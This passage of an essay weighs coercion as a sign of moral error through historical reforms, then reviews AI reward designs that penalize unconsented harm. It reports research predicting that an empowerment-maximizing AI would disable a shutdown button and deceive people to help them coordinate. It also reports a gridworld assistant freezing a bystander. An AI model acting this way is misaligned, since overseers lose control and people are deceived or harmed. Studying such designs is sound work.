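Harlan's argument resembles Kant's hindering of a hindrance, but someone who skips a vaccination isn't coercing anybody. *Would it be legally justified to impose vaccination in Israel?* reads the decision as an application of Mill's harm principle, because people who refuse can infect others. Mill's principle fits better, but exempting any policy aimed at people who endanger others from the warning sign would be risky. Eugenicists claimed that the children of the "feeble-minded" would fill the prisons, so their program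 would have been exempt too.

Holmes made nearly that argument. He had voted with Harlan in *Jacobson* in 1905, and he cited the case in *Buck v. Bell* when he compared sterilization to vaccination, as the text on Encyclopedia Virginia shows. *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* points out that the Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck*.

Part of Harlan's opinion does lend itself to this use. He quoted a New York court's view that legislators may act on what the people believe promotes the common welfare, "whether it does in fact or not". Virginia's legislators could have made the same argument for acting on popular beliefs about heredity.

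In practice, though, the two policies had little in common. According to Jacobson's own lawyers, no American state vaccinated people by force. The Cambridge order applied to the whole city, including the board members who issued it. Jacobson could pay the $5 fine and stay unvaccinated. His lawyers at the Supreme Court were trying to win his case. Harlan said that courts could step in if vaccination would endanger a particular adult's health, and that forcing it on such a person might be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree".

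Vaccination worked, but it is harder to say how much compulsion added. According to a footnote to the opinion, 46 percent of unvaccinated people caught smallpox in an outbreak in the German town of Chemnitz in 1870–71, compared with fewer than 2 percent of vaccinated people. Jacobson's lawyers argued that 34 states had no compulsory vaccination law and suffered no more from smallpox than states that had one. But the same footnote reports that public vaccinations of English infants rose from about 181,000 a year to 409,000 after Parliament made vaccination compulsory in 1853, which is fairly good evidence that compulsion got more people vaccinated, at least at first.

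### Prohibition

From January 1920 the Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks in the United States. Churches and women's organizations had campaigned for such a ban for decades, partly to protect wives and children from drunken men. Forty-six of the 48 states ratified it.

Drinking probably fell to about a third of its pre-Prohibition level at first, then climbed back to 60 or 70 percent of that level within several years. Gangs took over much of the trade and bribed the police. Bad liquor killed many drinkers, and some of it was industrial alcohol that manufacturers had poisoned on the government's orders. The Depression made taxing alcohol again more attractive, and the country repealed the amendment in December 1933.

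Anyone who distrusted coercion in general would have been right about Prohibition, but someone using the narrower sign would have missed it, because most people who wanted to drink could vote. Their votes didn't all count equally, because Congress failed to reapportion seats after the 1920 census, leaving the cities, where Prohibition was least popular, underrepresented. Southern states also kept most Black citizens from voting. Even so, national Prohibition lasted less than fourteen years, far less than Virginia's sterilization program.

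Having a voice didn't stop Americans from making the mistake, but it helped them undo it. The narrower sign may therefore be better at identifying lasting errors than errors in general. If so, the errors it misses will tend to do less harm, because the people who suffer from them can do something about them.

### Relief in the Irish famine

Blight destroyed part of Ireland's potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. Lord John Russell's government, which took office that summer, relied mostly on private merchants to supply food and offered hungry people paid work, largely on roads. By March 1847 more than 700,000 people were doing this work. The wages often could not feed a family at famine prices, and many people were already too weak to work.

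The government then tried soup kitchens, which were feeding about three million people a day by July. It closed them that autumn and left relief to the Irish poor law, which local taxpayers had to fund even where they were nearly bankrupt. About a million people died in the famine, and more than a million emigrated.

British relief policy during the Irish famine was partly a moral reform program. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official in charge of relief, thought generous aid would keep Irish landlords and tenants dependent on the state, and wanted them to learn to rely on themselves. Ireland sent members to Parliament, but hardly any of the people who starved could vote. Over the whole famine, the government spent at most about half as much on relief as the £20 million it had paid West Indian slaveholders.

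There was some coercion. Landlords evicted tens of thousands of families, often with police or soldiers present, and from June 1847 the law denied relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, so people had to give up their land to eat. But the main harm in 1846 and early 1847 came from giving too little help too late.

It is better to accept that the sign misses this kind of error than to stretch the definition of coercion to cover it. One could argue that if starving people were entitled to food, then "build this road or go hungry" was a threat. The comparison with England gives this argument some support, because the English poor had a much stronger claim to relief than the Irish poor, whose poor law gave them no right to it. But every stingy budget could then count as coercive, and the sign would lose most of its use. In Ireland, the people's lack of a voice would have been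 a much better warning than the amount of force the government used.

### Closing the asylums

American state mental hospitals held about 559,000 patients in 1955, many of them against their will. By 1980 they held about 130,000, although the country's population had grown by more than a third. New drugs, tight state budgets and lawsuits all contributed. Kenneth Donaldson, whom Florida had confined for almost fifteen years although he was not dangerous, brought one of the lawsuits. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled in his case that a state cannot simply confine a harmless person who can live safely outside, alone or with the help of willing family or friends.

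The results depended heavily on where the patients went. When two large London hospitals were closing, researchers followed about 700 long-stay patients who moved out. Five years later, most wanted to stay in their new homes, many of which had staff, and very few had become homeless. The United States built roughly half of the 1,500 or so community mental health centers it had planned. Many American patients moved into nursing homes, and others became homeless or went to jail.

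Critics who say that jails simply replaced the asylums are exaggerating. Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll estimated that deinstitutionalization explains only 4 to 7 percent of the growth in American incarceration between 1980 and 2000. That is still tens of thousands of people for whom the reform replaced one kind of confinement with another. Counting only the empty hospital beds would therefore overstate how much coercion fell.

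A mixed verdict also complicates the comparison, because calculating the likelihood ratio requires classing every reform as either an error or a correction. Counting deinstitutionalization as an error lowers the narrower sign's ratio in the table from 3.3 to 2.9, while counting it as a correction raises the ratio to 4.

### Why nobody knows the real rates

The twelve reforms in the table were chosen because they are famous or because they are hard cases for the warning sign, so they are a very poor sample. Famous errors in particular tend to be dramatic, as force is, so errors that involved force are probably overrepresented among them.

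In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reforms, 300 are errors and 700 are corrections. Half of each group used coercion, so coercion does not help tell them apart. Historians cover 60 percent of the coercive errors and 20 percent of all other reforms. Their books then contain 120 errors, 90 of them coercive, and 140 corrections, 70 of them coercive. A reader would find coercion in 75 percent of the errors and 50 percent of the corrections, and wrongly conclude that coercion is a warning sign.

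The problem gets worse if people stop noticing coercion that worked. Governments make homeowners connect to sewers and drivers wear seat belts, but few people would think of either rule as a coercive moral reform. If readers overlook the coercion in half of those 70 corrections, only 25 percent of corrections will seem to involve coercion. The likelihood ratio will then seem to be 3, nearly the table's ratio for the narrower sign, although the true ratio is 1.

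People also judge uses of the warning sign by how the reform turned out. In *Points on the Repeal of the Compulsory Vaccination Law*, an 1895 speech to the Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League, a Brooklyn doctor named Fincke called New York's law "a veritable force bill" that took away people's right to their own bodies. He complained that the "dreadful epidemic" behind it amounted to 385 cases in half a year, in a city of nearly a million. If vaccination had done more harm than good, his speech would now seem like an early and brave use of the warning sign.

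The verdict on vaccine mandates could still change. Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, has likened them to slavery (Michigan Public, *So far, Florida has failed to end vaccine mandates*, 2026). The Republican speaker of the Florida House refused in April 2026 to bring the issue to a vote (KFF Health News, *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*). But a proposed state rule would stop requiring four vaccines for daycare or school (Sexton, *Number of plaintiffs in vaccine rule challenge grows by two*, 2026). Doctors are challenging the rule, and the hearing is set for December (WUSF, *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18*, 2026).

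In a February 2026 poll, 74 percent of Americans said the government should require healthy children to be vaccinated to attend school, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Poll* (2026). But Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) found that Republican support for such requirements was still falling. If opinion turned far enough against school mandates, they would be counted as an error instead of a correction, even though they had been no more coercive than before.

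Another problem with the narrower sign is that it was derived from the same cases it now explains. Each of its conditions helps to exempt a reform that would otherwise be a counterexample, such as abolition or vaccination. There are independent reasons for these conditions, but a sign with enough conditions can fit any twelve reforms perfectly without helping anyone judge another one.

A fairer test would start with a list that nobody had chosen for this purpose, such as every social reform the British Parliament enacted between 1830 and 1914. The researchers would define the warning sign in advance. One group would mark each law for coercion, voice and exit using only documents from the time, and a separate group would judge how it turned out. The second group would still be judging by today's standards, but the sample would include unremarkable reforms.

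### Appiah's signs

In a 2010 *Washington Post* article, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked which present practices future generations will condemn. Green (2010), in *What will future generations condemn us for?*, quotes the three signs he proposed:

1. People have already heard the arguments against the practice, as they had with slavery for centuries.
2. Its defenders mostly appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral arguments.
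3. Its supporters avoid learning facts that would trouble them, as people did who ate sugar without thinking about who grew it.

Appiah's three signs don't include coercion. They are about how people defend a practice, so they could identify a harm that involves no force. Irish famine relief shows at least two of them, since many people objected at the time and the government's defenders appealed to the laws of economics. Virginia's sterilizations arguably show all three, since Holmes also pleaded necessity and Laughlin never examined Carrie Buck.

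Unfortunately, *Jacobson* looks nearly as bad. People had been arguing against vaccination for a century, Harlan appealed to "paramount necessity", and the trial court refused to hear evidence of what vaccination had done to the defendant. Harlan did address the facts, though, in a long footnote of medical statistics. Prohibition looks better than it should, because its supporters constantly made moral arguments for it.

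Combining coercion with Appiah's signs would probably add less evidence than multiplying their likelihood ratios implies. If coercion had a ratio of 2 and Appiah's signs also had a ratio of 2, multiplying would give a reform that showed both a ratio of 4, raising the illustrative 30 percent chance of error to 63 percent. But this is valid only if the signs are independent, apart from their shared link with error. They probably aren't, since people who force a policy on others have a strong motive to plead necessity and to avoid finding out what it does.

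GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?* reports Appiah's warning that it is hard to tell at the time which movements will come to look like abolition and which like Prohibition. The direction of coercion helps somewhat, because slaveholders were holding people by force and most brewers weren't, though Prohibitionists would have replied that drunken husbands were. First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* offers a different explanation of why horror at slavery grew while enthusiasm for Prohibition died out. It argues that slavery denied the human worth of a whole group of people, and that Appiah's list lacks this element. That denial may well be the deeper wrong, but the article also says that such wrongs are the hardest to see at the time. This is a serious drawback in a warning sign, and coercion such as an order to operate on someone is much easier to see.

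Appiah suggested that future generations might condemn prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and damage to the environment. In a Big Think interview, *We Should Be Ashamed of Our Prisons*, he said that the United States holds a quarter of the world's prisoners. A test for coercion would flag prisons, though many prisoners are there because they coerced somebody else. It would flag meat production only if it covered animals, and it would mostly miss environmental damage, which harms future people but doesn't force them to do anything.

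The columnist Ross Douthat answered Appiah by suggesting abortion, which he thought fit the three signs neatly. Coercion doesn't settle that case either, because a ban forces women to continue pregnancies, while people who think a fetus has the same rights as a child see abortion itself as lethal force against someone who can't object.

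## Could a reward signal encode the asymmetry?

If coercing unconsenting people is evidence of error, a developer could try to account for that in training with a reward signal that penalizes a burden more heavily when it falls on someone who has not agreed to it. That could change the advice a model gives about reforms and how an AI agent treats bystanders while it works for someone else.

Some developers already ask models to consider consent. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells them to weigh harms against benefits. The text in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) lists "whether consent was given" as one factor in that judgment. The model has to decide how much that factor matters.

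Ordinary training on people's preferences probably adds little protection. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or take over their value judgments and decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

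The researchers then tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited this kind of harm and used the model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Its picks were harmful about as often as answers chosen without it. Sharma and colleagues want developers to make users' empowerment an explicit part of the training signal. The study covered only harm to users, but a reward that does so little to protect the people giving the ratings is unlikely to do more for people who never see the conversation.

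### A penalty on unconsented cost

The simplest design subtracts a multiple of the cost that a proposal puts on people who haven't agreed to it:

score = benefit − w × imposed cost

If the weight w is 1, an imposed burden counts the same as any other, and a higher weight makes it count more. The numbers below are illustrative and use w = 3.

| Proposal | Benefit | Imposed cost | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
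| Abolition by war | 100 | 40, on owners and combatants | −20 |
| Sterilization, as its backers saw it in 1927 | 100 | 10 | +70 |
| Sterilization, as most people see it now | 0 | 100 | −300 |

The formula gives abolition a negative score and the sterilization program that Holmes upheld a positive one. No other weight fixes both results, because abolition gets a positive score only if w is below 2.5, and the 1927 version of sterilization gets a negative score only if w is above 10. A rater who shared Holmes's view that patients often didn't feel the loss would enter a small number for the harm, which would still be small after tripling. With today's inputs, sterilization gets a negative score at any positive weight.

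The weight does provide a margin for error. With w = 3, a proposal passes only if its stated benefit is more than three times its stated harm. The formula would therefore still reject a harmful program whose backers exaggerated its benefit up to threefold. That helps against ordinary optimism, but the errors of 1927 were much larger.

Taking the direction of coercion into account would raise abolition's score. If 25 of the 40 units fell on slaveholders and on soldiers defending slavery, a penalty that excluded those units would give abolition a score of 100 − 3 × 15 = 55. But a rater who accepted the eugenicists' claim of self-defense would also exclude the harm to patients, and sterilization would score 100.

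Penalties of this kind already have a precise form. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm as the amount by which someone ends up worse off than they would have been under a default action, such as giving no treatment. They then subtract the harm h, times a weight λ, from the person's ordinary utility U:

V = U − λh

They illustrate the idea with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have a survival rate of 80 percent, so a reward based only on survival scores them equally. But half of the people the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. With λ = 2, equivalent to w = 3 in the simpler formula, the first treatment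 scores 0.8 and the second 0.6, which matches doctors' preference for the first.

This definition usefully separates a reform that fails to help some people from one that leaves them worse off. But it doesn't mention consent, so a patient who knowingly chose the riskier treatment would get the same score as one whom doctors forced to take it. A developer would have to add that distinction. Survival rates alone also can't show the harm, because measuring it requires knowing what would have happened to each person otherwise. That is hard to know for a drug and much harder for a reform that changes a whole society.

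### A test of penalizing coercion

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, penalized coercion directly. They wanted a chatbot that supports distressed people without pressuring them or making them dependent, and scored its replies with this formula:

U = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

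Four small models each rate one quality of a reply from 1 to 5. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, and the system sends the one with the highest score. On 200 invented conversations, the system's average score was 0.41, which was 0.25 higher than the same chatbot fine-tuned on example replies and 0.07 higher than a version trained by preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. About four-fifths of the gain over fine-tuning came from the coercion rating, which fell from 2.05 to 1.89, while supportiveness did not change.

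These gains are weak evidence because a system that picks replies by a score will usually do well on that score. One human annotator compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's reply in 14, close to the 12 expected by chance.

The preference-optimized version is more informative about training, because Manir and Oates used the same formula to rank its training pairs. It scored 0.18 higher than the fine-tuned chatbot. A model can therefore learn from a penalty on coercion, at least as those four small models measure it. But the study measured only coercion of the user, so a polite reply that helped an official draft a sterilization order could score well.

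### A ban on unconsented cost

A developer who distrusts weights could impose a hard constraint, under which the model picks the most beneficial option among those that place no burden on anyone who hasn't agreed to it. No benefit would be large enough to justify an exception.

Taken literally, this rule forbids taxation, since some taxpayers always object. It also forbids compulsory schooling, because a seven-year-old can't give informed consent and some parents refuse. It can even forbid every available option, in which case it gives no guidance. If repealing the Contagious Diseases Acts made some soldiers ill, repeal harmed people who hadn't agreed to it, but keeping the Acts harmed the women subjected to them.

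In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found constraints too inflexible for the similar problem of keeping AI agents from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. A rule against anything irreversible would protect the vase, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues say constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid.

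That is a good argument for narrow bans. "Never help to sterilize someone without their consent" would have blocked the Virginia program without touching schools or taxes. But people know to write that rule because of what happened in Virginia and elsewhere, and a list of past errors may not include the next one. A general ban would need exceptions, perhaps like those medical research has for people who can't consent, and someone would have to judge when they apply.

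A ban also depends on accurate records of consent. If an official recorded a signature obtained under pressure as consent, the ban would not cover the burdens imposed on the signer.

### Worse off than what?

Both a penalty and a ban need a baseline, because a cost is always a loss compared with something. Krakovna and colleagues showed how a bad choice of baseline can teach an agent to behave badly. Their agent's total reward at each step is

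r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty. They compared three baselines:

- **The world as it was at the start.** In a simulated sushi restaurant, this gives the agent a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating is irreversible. An agent with this baseline might obstruct anyone who tried to abolish slavery.
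- **The world as it would be if the agent had never acted.** Here the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. It then has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. By the same logic, an agent rewarded for freeing people might push them back toward their old condition afterwards.
- **The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This charges the agent once for each action, which removes the reason to undo good work. To catch delayed damage, the method also predicts what each action will lead to.

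The third baseline is the best for avoiding side effects. But under it, an agent receives no penalty for leaving slavery in place, because the slavery would have continued anyway.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a way around this by adding a default level of well-being. An action harms someone only if it leaves them both below that default and worse off than an alternative would have. If the default for everyone is the life of a free person who owns no slaves, emancipation does not harm an owner whom it leaves at that level. This is again a moralized baseline, and whether an action counts as harm depends largely on the default chosen. The paper takes the default as given and calls choosing it complicated. It also allows someone else to define what is good for the person affected, such as a parent deciding whether a child is worse off without ice cream. Virginia's officials claimed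 the same authority to decide what was good for their patients.

The result depends heavily on whether the baseline includes a penalty for the existing practice. Suppose slavery imposes 100 units of harm on enslaved people, and abolition imposes 40 on owners and combatants. If the reward signal penalizes both options with w = 3, keeping slavery scores −300 and abolition scores −120. Abolition then scores higher at any positive weight, without a separate benefit term.

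Eugenicists could have used the same accounting. They believed that the children of "feeble-minded" parents would burden taxpayers who had never agreed to support them. If they had put that burden at 100 units and the patients' loss at 10, doing nothing would score −300 and sterilization −30. A baseline that recognizes harm from inaction is fairer to reformers, but it also lets them justify coercion by inventing a harm.

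### The pull toward doing nothing

Penalizing only what an agent does makes inaction attractive. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained AI agents with a penalty for breaking rules and no reward for completing the task. The agents learned to avoid acting, and their success rate fell to zero in every run.

The penalty worked much better alongside a reward for results. On a set of command-line tasks, adding the penalty to this reward cut destructive actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt and raised productive actions from 4 to about 13. The agents succeeded roughly one time in ten with or without the penalty. Li and Shi advise developers to penalize specific bad actions and never a mere lack of progress.

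Their reasoning partly supports the warning sign. Software can often detect a bad move with little computation even when it can't tell whether the agent is making progress, much as coercion is easier to recognize than moral error. But the rules in these experiments had little to do with whether the agent finished its task, so following them did little to hinder it. By contrast, compulsion is often part of how a reform works, as when an attendance law depends on enforcement.

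A computer can also check whether a command-line task is complete, while people usually dispute the benefits of a moral reform. If raters disagreed so much that every answer got about the same score for benefit, the coercion penalty would account for most of the difference in total scores. Training would then favor whichever answer recommended the least action. A model trained that way would probably produce little criticism of British relief policy in Ireland in 1846, which used little force and let people starve.

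### Counting what people can still do

An alternative is to measure how much power people have over what happens to them. Empowerment, in the technical sense, is how much an agent's actions influence what happens next, measured in bits. Someone who can reliably choose among four results has 2 bits, and someone whose every action leads to the same result has none.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used this measure to study bystanders who never agreed to an AI assistant's presence. They define a bystander's disempowerment D as

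D = J(reference) − J(learned)

where J is the bystander's empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps counting for less. The first J is for a reference assistant that acts at random, and the second is for the trained assistant. If D is positive, the trained assistant has taken power away from the bystander.

The experiments used simulated worlds of 25 squares, with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each tried to reach goals, while an assistant learned to help only the user. For each of four kinds of assistant, the researchers generated 100 layouts and trained the assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

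| What the assistant could do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where an assistant trained on the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander, apparently because the bystander's movements got in the way. The assistant trained on the user's empowerment could also freeze the bystander, but the bystander lost power in only 27 percent of layouts. The researchers suggest that this assistant already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so freezing them added less to its reward. How often a powerful assistant harmed bystanders therefore depended heavily on what its reward measured.

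In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box that blocked the way out. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission because the reference assistant moves boxes at random and would sometimes free the bystander by accident. The choice of baseline matters here too, since leaving the box there would not count as disempowerment if the reference assistant did nothing.

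The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander gained power in 52 percent of them, with no significant change in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the researchers had no principled way to decide how much weight to give each person.

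### An objective that favors the powerless

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an answer to the weighting problem. They first measure each person's power, I, by how many possible goals the person could attain and how reliably. Someone who could certainly attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, so 1 bit means two goals and 6 bits means 64. They then combine everyone's power into a single number:

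P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people affected. Someone with 1 bit of power adds far more to it than someone with 6. A larger sum makes P smaller, so the best way to raise P is usually to help the people with the least power. The parameter ξ, which can be any positive number, controls how strongly the formula favors them. The examples here use ξ = 1.

Suppose one slaveholder has 6 bits of power and ten enslaved people have 1 bit each. The sum is 1/64 + 10/2, or about 5.02, and P is about −2.33. Abolition lowers the owner to 5 bits and raises each of the others to 4. The sum falls to 1/32 + 10/16, or about 0.66, and P rises to about 0.61. The owner's loss barely affects P, even though the formula has no rule against owning people. This is an improvement on the simple penalty, which rejected abolition.

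The formula gives the owner little protection, though. If emancipation left the owner with no power at all, P would still rise to −0.70. A gentler abolition would score higher, but even a brutal one would score above slavery.

Suppose a patient has 3 bits of power and 99 other people have 4 bits each. A forced operation reduces the patient to 1 bit and gives everyone else a little more.

| | Total power | P |
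| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the operation | 399 | −2.658 |
| After, if each of the others gains 0.05 bits | 401.95 | −2.695 |
| After, if each of the others gains 0.1 bits | 406.9 | −2.649 |

With the smaller gain, total power rises but P falls slightly, so the formula rules out an operation that simple addition would allow. With the larger gain, P rises and the formula allows the operation. The break-even point is a gain of about 0.09 bits each. In terms of goals, the patient drops from eight to two, and P breaks even if the others each go from 16 to about 17.1.

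A higher ξ gives stronger protection. At ξ = 3, no gain to the 99 others could outweigh the patient's loss, but if there were more than about 500 others, a large enough gain to each of them could. Heitzig and Potham prove a similar limit for a person's last bit. At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can justify taking someone from 1 bit to zero, but large enough gains to two such people can. For any given population, a developer could set ξ high enough to rule out such trades. But the formula would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power, and a tiny loss to one of them could outweigh a large gain for everyone else.

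Unlike a ban, a measure of power can favor compulsory schooling, because Heitzig and Potham also add up power over time. In a simple version for one person, each year contributes 2^(−I) to a sum, and a smaller sum is better. Suppose school reduces a child's power from 3 bits to 2 for ten years, then leaves them with 5 bits instead of 3 for the next forty. If each year counts 4 percent less than the one before, the sum is 2.51 with school and 2.72 without it, so school is better. At 5 percent, the sums are 2.33 and 2.31, so school is slightly worse. An official who believed that a residential school would give Indigenous children more options as adults could have entered the same numbers.

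The formula also has no term for consent, so P falls even when someone gladly gives up most of their options to join a kibbutz, and rises even when someone is forced to accept more options. In his opinion on Carrie Buck, Holmes argued that sterilization would let people leave institutions that would otherwise have to confine them. If confinement is the baseline, the formula could count sterilization followed by release as a gain in power, depending on how much weight it gives to the ability to have children and whether it treats the confinement as part of the harm.

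The proposal is still theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham predict some behavior that is not reassuring. In their model, an AI system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because losing its help for good would reduce people's power. The system might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. In both cases, it would override or deceive people in order to empower them.

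The formula also takes the list of people as given, and Heitzig and Potham expect problems in deciding who belongs on it. Adding a person makes the sum larger and P smaller, especially if that person has little power. If a developer used the formula to compare futures with different populations, it could favor preventing the births of people likely to have few options, and so repeat part of the reasoning behind the sterilization laws.

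## Would human raters or models recognize the coercion?

A penalty on unconsented harm does nothing if the raters believe that all the necessary consent was given. Raters in 1927 might well have believed this about Carrie Buck. She had a guardian, a court had approved her sterilization, and the operation was supposed to let her leave the institution. A 1929 text that Encyclopedia Virginia reprints called sterilization followed by release "a just and humane procedure". The text added that it was also good economics because it turned "a definite liability into a reasonable asset".

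A rater would have applied the penalty only if they noticed the compulsion and believed that Buck had the right to give or refuse consent. The compulsion was easy to notice, but a rater who believed she was feeble-minded would have given her refusal about as much weight as a toddler's refusal to see a dentist.

Hiring more raters could make the majority's judgment worse if each rater is more likely to be wrong than right about coercion. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 independent raters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each rater is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time.

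Raters today know how the Buck case turned out, but they could make the same mistake about anyone they consider unable to consent. In 2022 the National Women's Law Center counted 31 states, plus Washington, D.C., whose laws allow a court to authorize the sterilization of some disabled people without their agreement. Some of these operations may be in the patient's interest. Still, a rater can't identify those cases from the phrase "approved by the guardian and the court," because that was also true in Virginia.

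Asking raters for facts and applying a fixed rule to their answers would probably help. Raters could be asked who requested the operation, what would have happened if the patient had refused, and who chose her guardian. A supporter of eugenics in 1927 could have answered these questions correctly, and the penalty could then have been applied whatever the rater thought of the patient. But the rule would also penalize a good decision by an honest guardian, and it couldn't account for facts that no outsider knew, such as her lawyer's reports to the other side.

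### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can now study part of this problem with language models. *ProgressGym* (2024), an early attempt, tuned 18 models on text from nine centuries. It set three tasks for methods of training AI values: tracking values as they change, predicting how they will change next, and managing the influence that people and AI systems have on each other's values. The models were adapted from a modern one, so they still contained modern knowledge.

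Predictions about where values are heading can also be wrong. More American states passed sterilization laws after *Buck v. Bell*, so someone who extrapolated the trend in 1927 would have expected moral progress to bring more sterilization.

Newer projects train a model from scratch on old text alone. The best known is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They trained it on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and court cases. They also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained it on web text. Differences between the two should therefore come mostly from their training data.

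TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), is about half that size, and its training text stops at 1913. Nearly 98 percent of that text comes from a collection of digitized Harvard library books, with small amounts of parliamentary debate, court proceedings and scientific papers. A model also needs examples of how to answer questions, and modern examples would bring in modern attitudes. Luo and colleagues therefore used only example answers whose words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". The chat version of talkie has picked up some modern habits because Claude judged its practice answers.

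These models have several weaknesses as stand-ins for a rater of the 1920s:

- **Later facts leak in.** Talkie can list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in 1933, and it has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. That is a serious problem for a test on eugenics, because the Nazi programs did much to discredit it.
- **The date is vague.** When the historian behind Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* asked talkie 100 times what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. Francis Galton didn't coin the word "eugenics" until 1883.
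- **They aren't very capable.** On a set of easy science questions, where guessing would get about a quarter right, TypewriterLM scored 43 percent and talkie 56. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77. An odd moral verdict from an old-text model may be confusion and have nothing to do with its period.

Models trained on old text do reproduce old prejudices, though. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports what two Polish models trained on pre-1918 text wrote when given a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller one produced a stock hostile figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote what looked like demographic analysis with made-up numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away. This is a single prompt that named the subject, so it doesn't show how often such text appears. But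 the larger model's answer is more worrying for anyone choosing a rater because it looked scientific, as did Harry Laughlin's evidence against Carrie Buck.

### Twelve moral questions

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far on moral questions with an old-text model. The researchers randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to talk with either talkie, the old-text model, or GPT-5.5, a modern one. Participants then guessed how their model would complete sentences such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household.

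People tend to think that earlier generations were more moral, and talking with talkie removed that belief. Participants rated how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind and honest, on a scale from 1 to 7. The talkie group rated today's people 0.80 points lower than people a century ago before the conversation and 0.07 points higher afterward. The GPT-5.5 group rated them 0.61 points lower before and 0.54 points lower afterward.

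The twelve sentences covered contraception, abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, interracial marriage, premarital sex, same-sex relations, physical punishment of children, gun permits, married women's work, women in high office, and gay teachers. The two models gave opposite results on ten of them. None of the twelve concerned eugenics or compulsory treatment, and no published study seems to have tested an old-text model on either subject.

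The closest item is about hitting a child who misbehaves. Yakura and colleagues recorded talkie's answer as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". That describes force as a benefit to the person who suffers it, as Virginia's statute did. But it is weak evidence of a period attitude, because talkie gave answers on both sides when they asked it repeatedly, and many parents today would agree with the recorded answer.

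It is also unclear how well talkie reflects what people thought. Yakura and colleagues compared its answers with the oldest polls they could find on eight of the questions. The answers matched the polls on five, and random guessing would have matched on about four. The polls date from after 1930, so opinion may have changed in between, but talkie's answers can't be treated as a survey of opinion in 1930.

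Surviving text over-represents literate people with connections to institutions, as Yakura and colleagues warn. When the historian at Res Obscura asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves, the personas they described were overwhelmingly male, with occupations that included physician, journalist and gentleman. Such people published a great deal about patients like Carrie Buck, who published almost nothing themselves. This bias is a serious problem for a historian, but it is partly an advantage for studying raters, because a panel of educated people in 1927 would have had much the same bias.

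The experiment also bears on whether old models could make today's raters more careful. Talkie changed participants' views of the past, but its users were not significantly more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to say they had reconsidered their own values. One participant wrote that it "made me wonder what we believe now that future generations will find shocking", but most seem to have concluded that their great-grandparents were worse than they had thought, which does not protect them from being wrong today.

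### What developers tell models about consent

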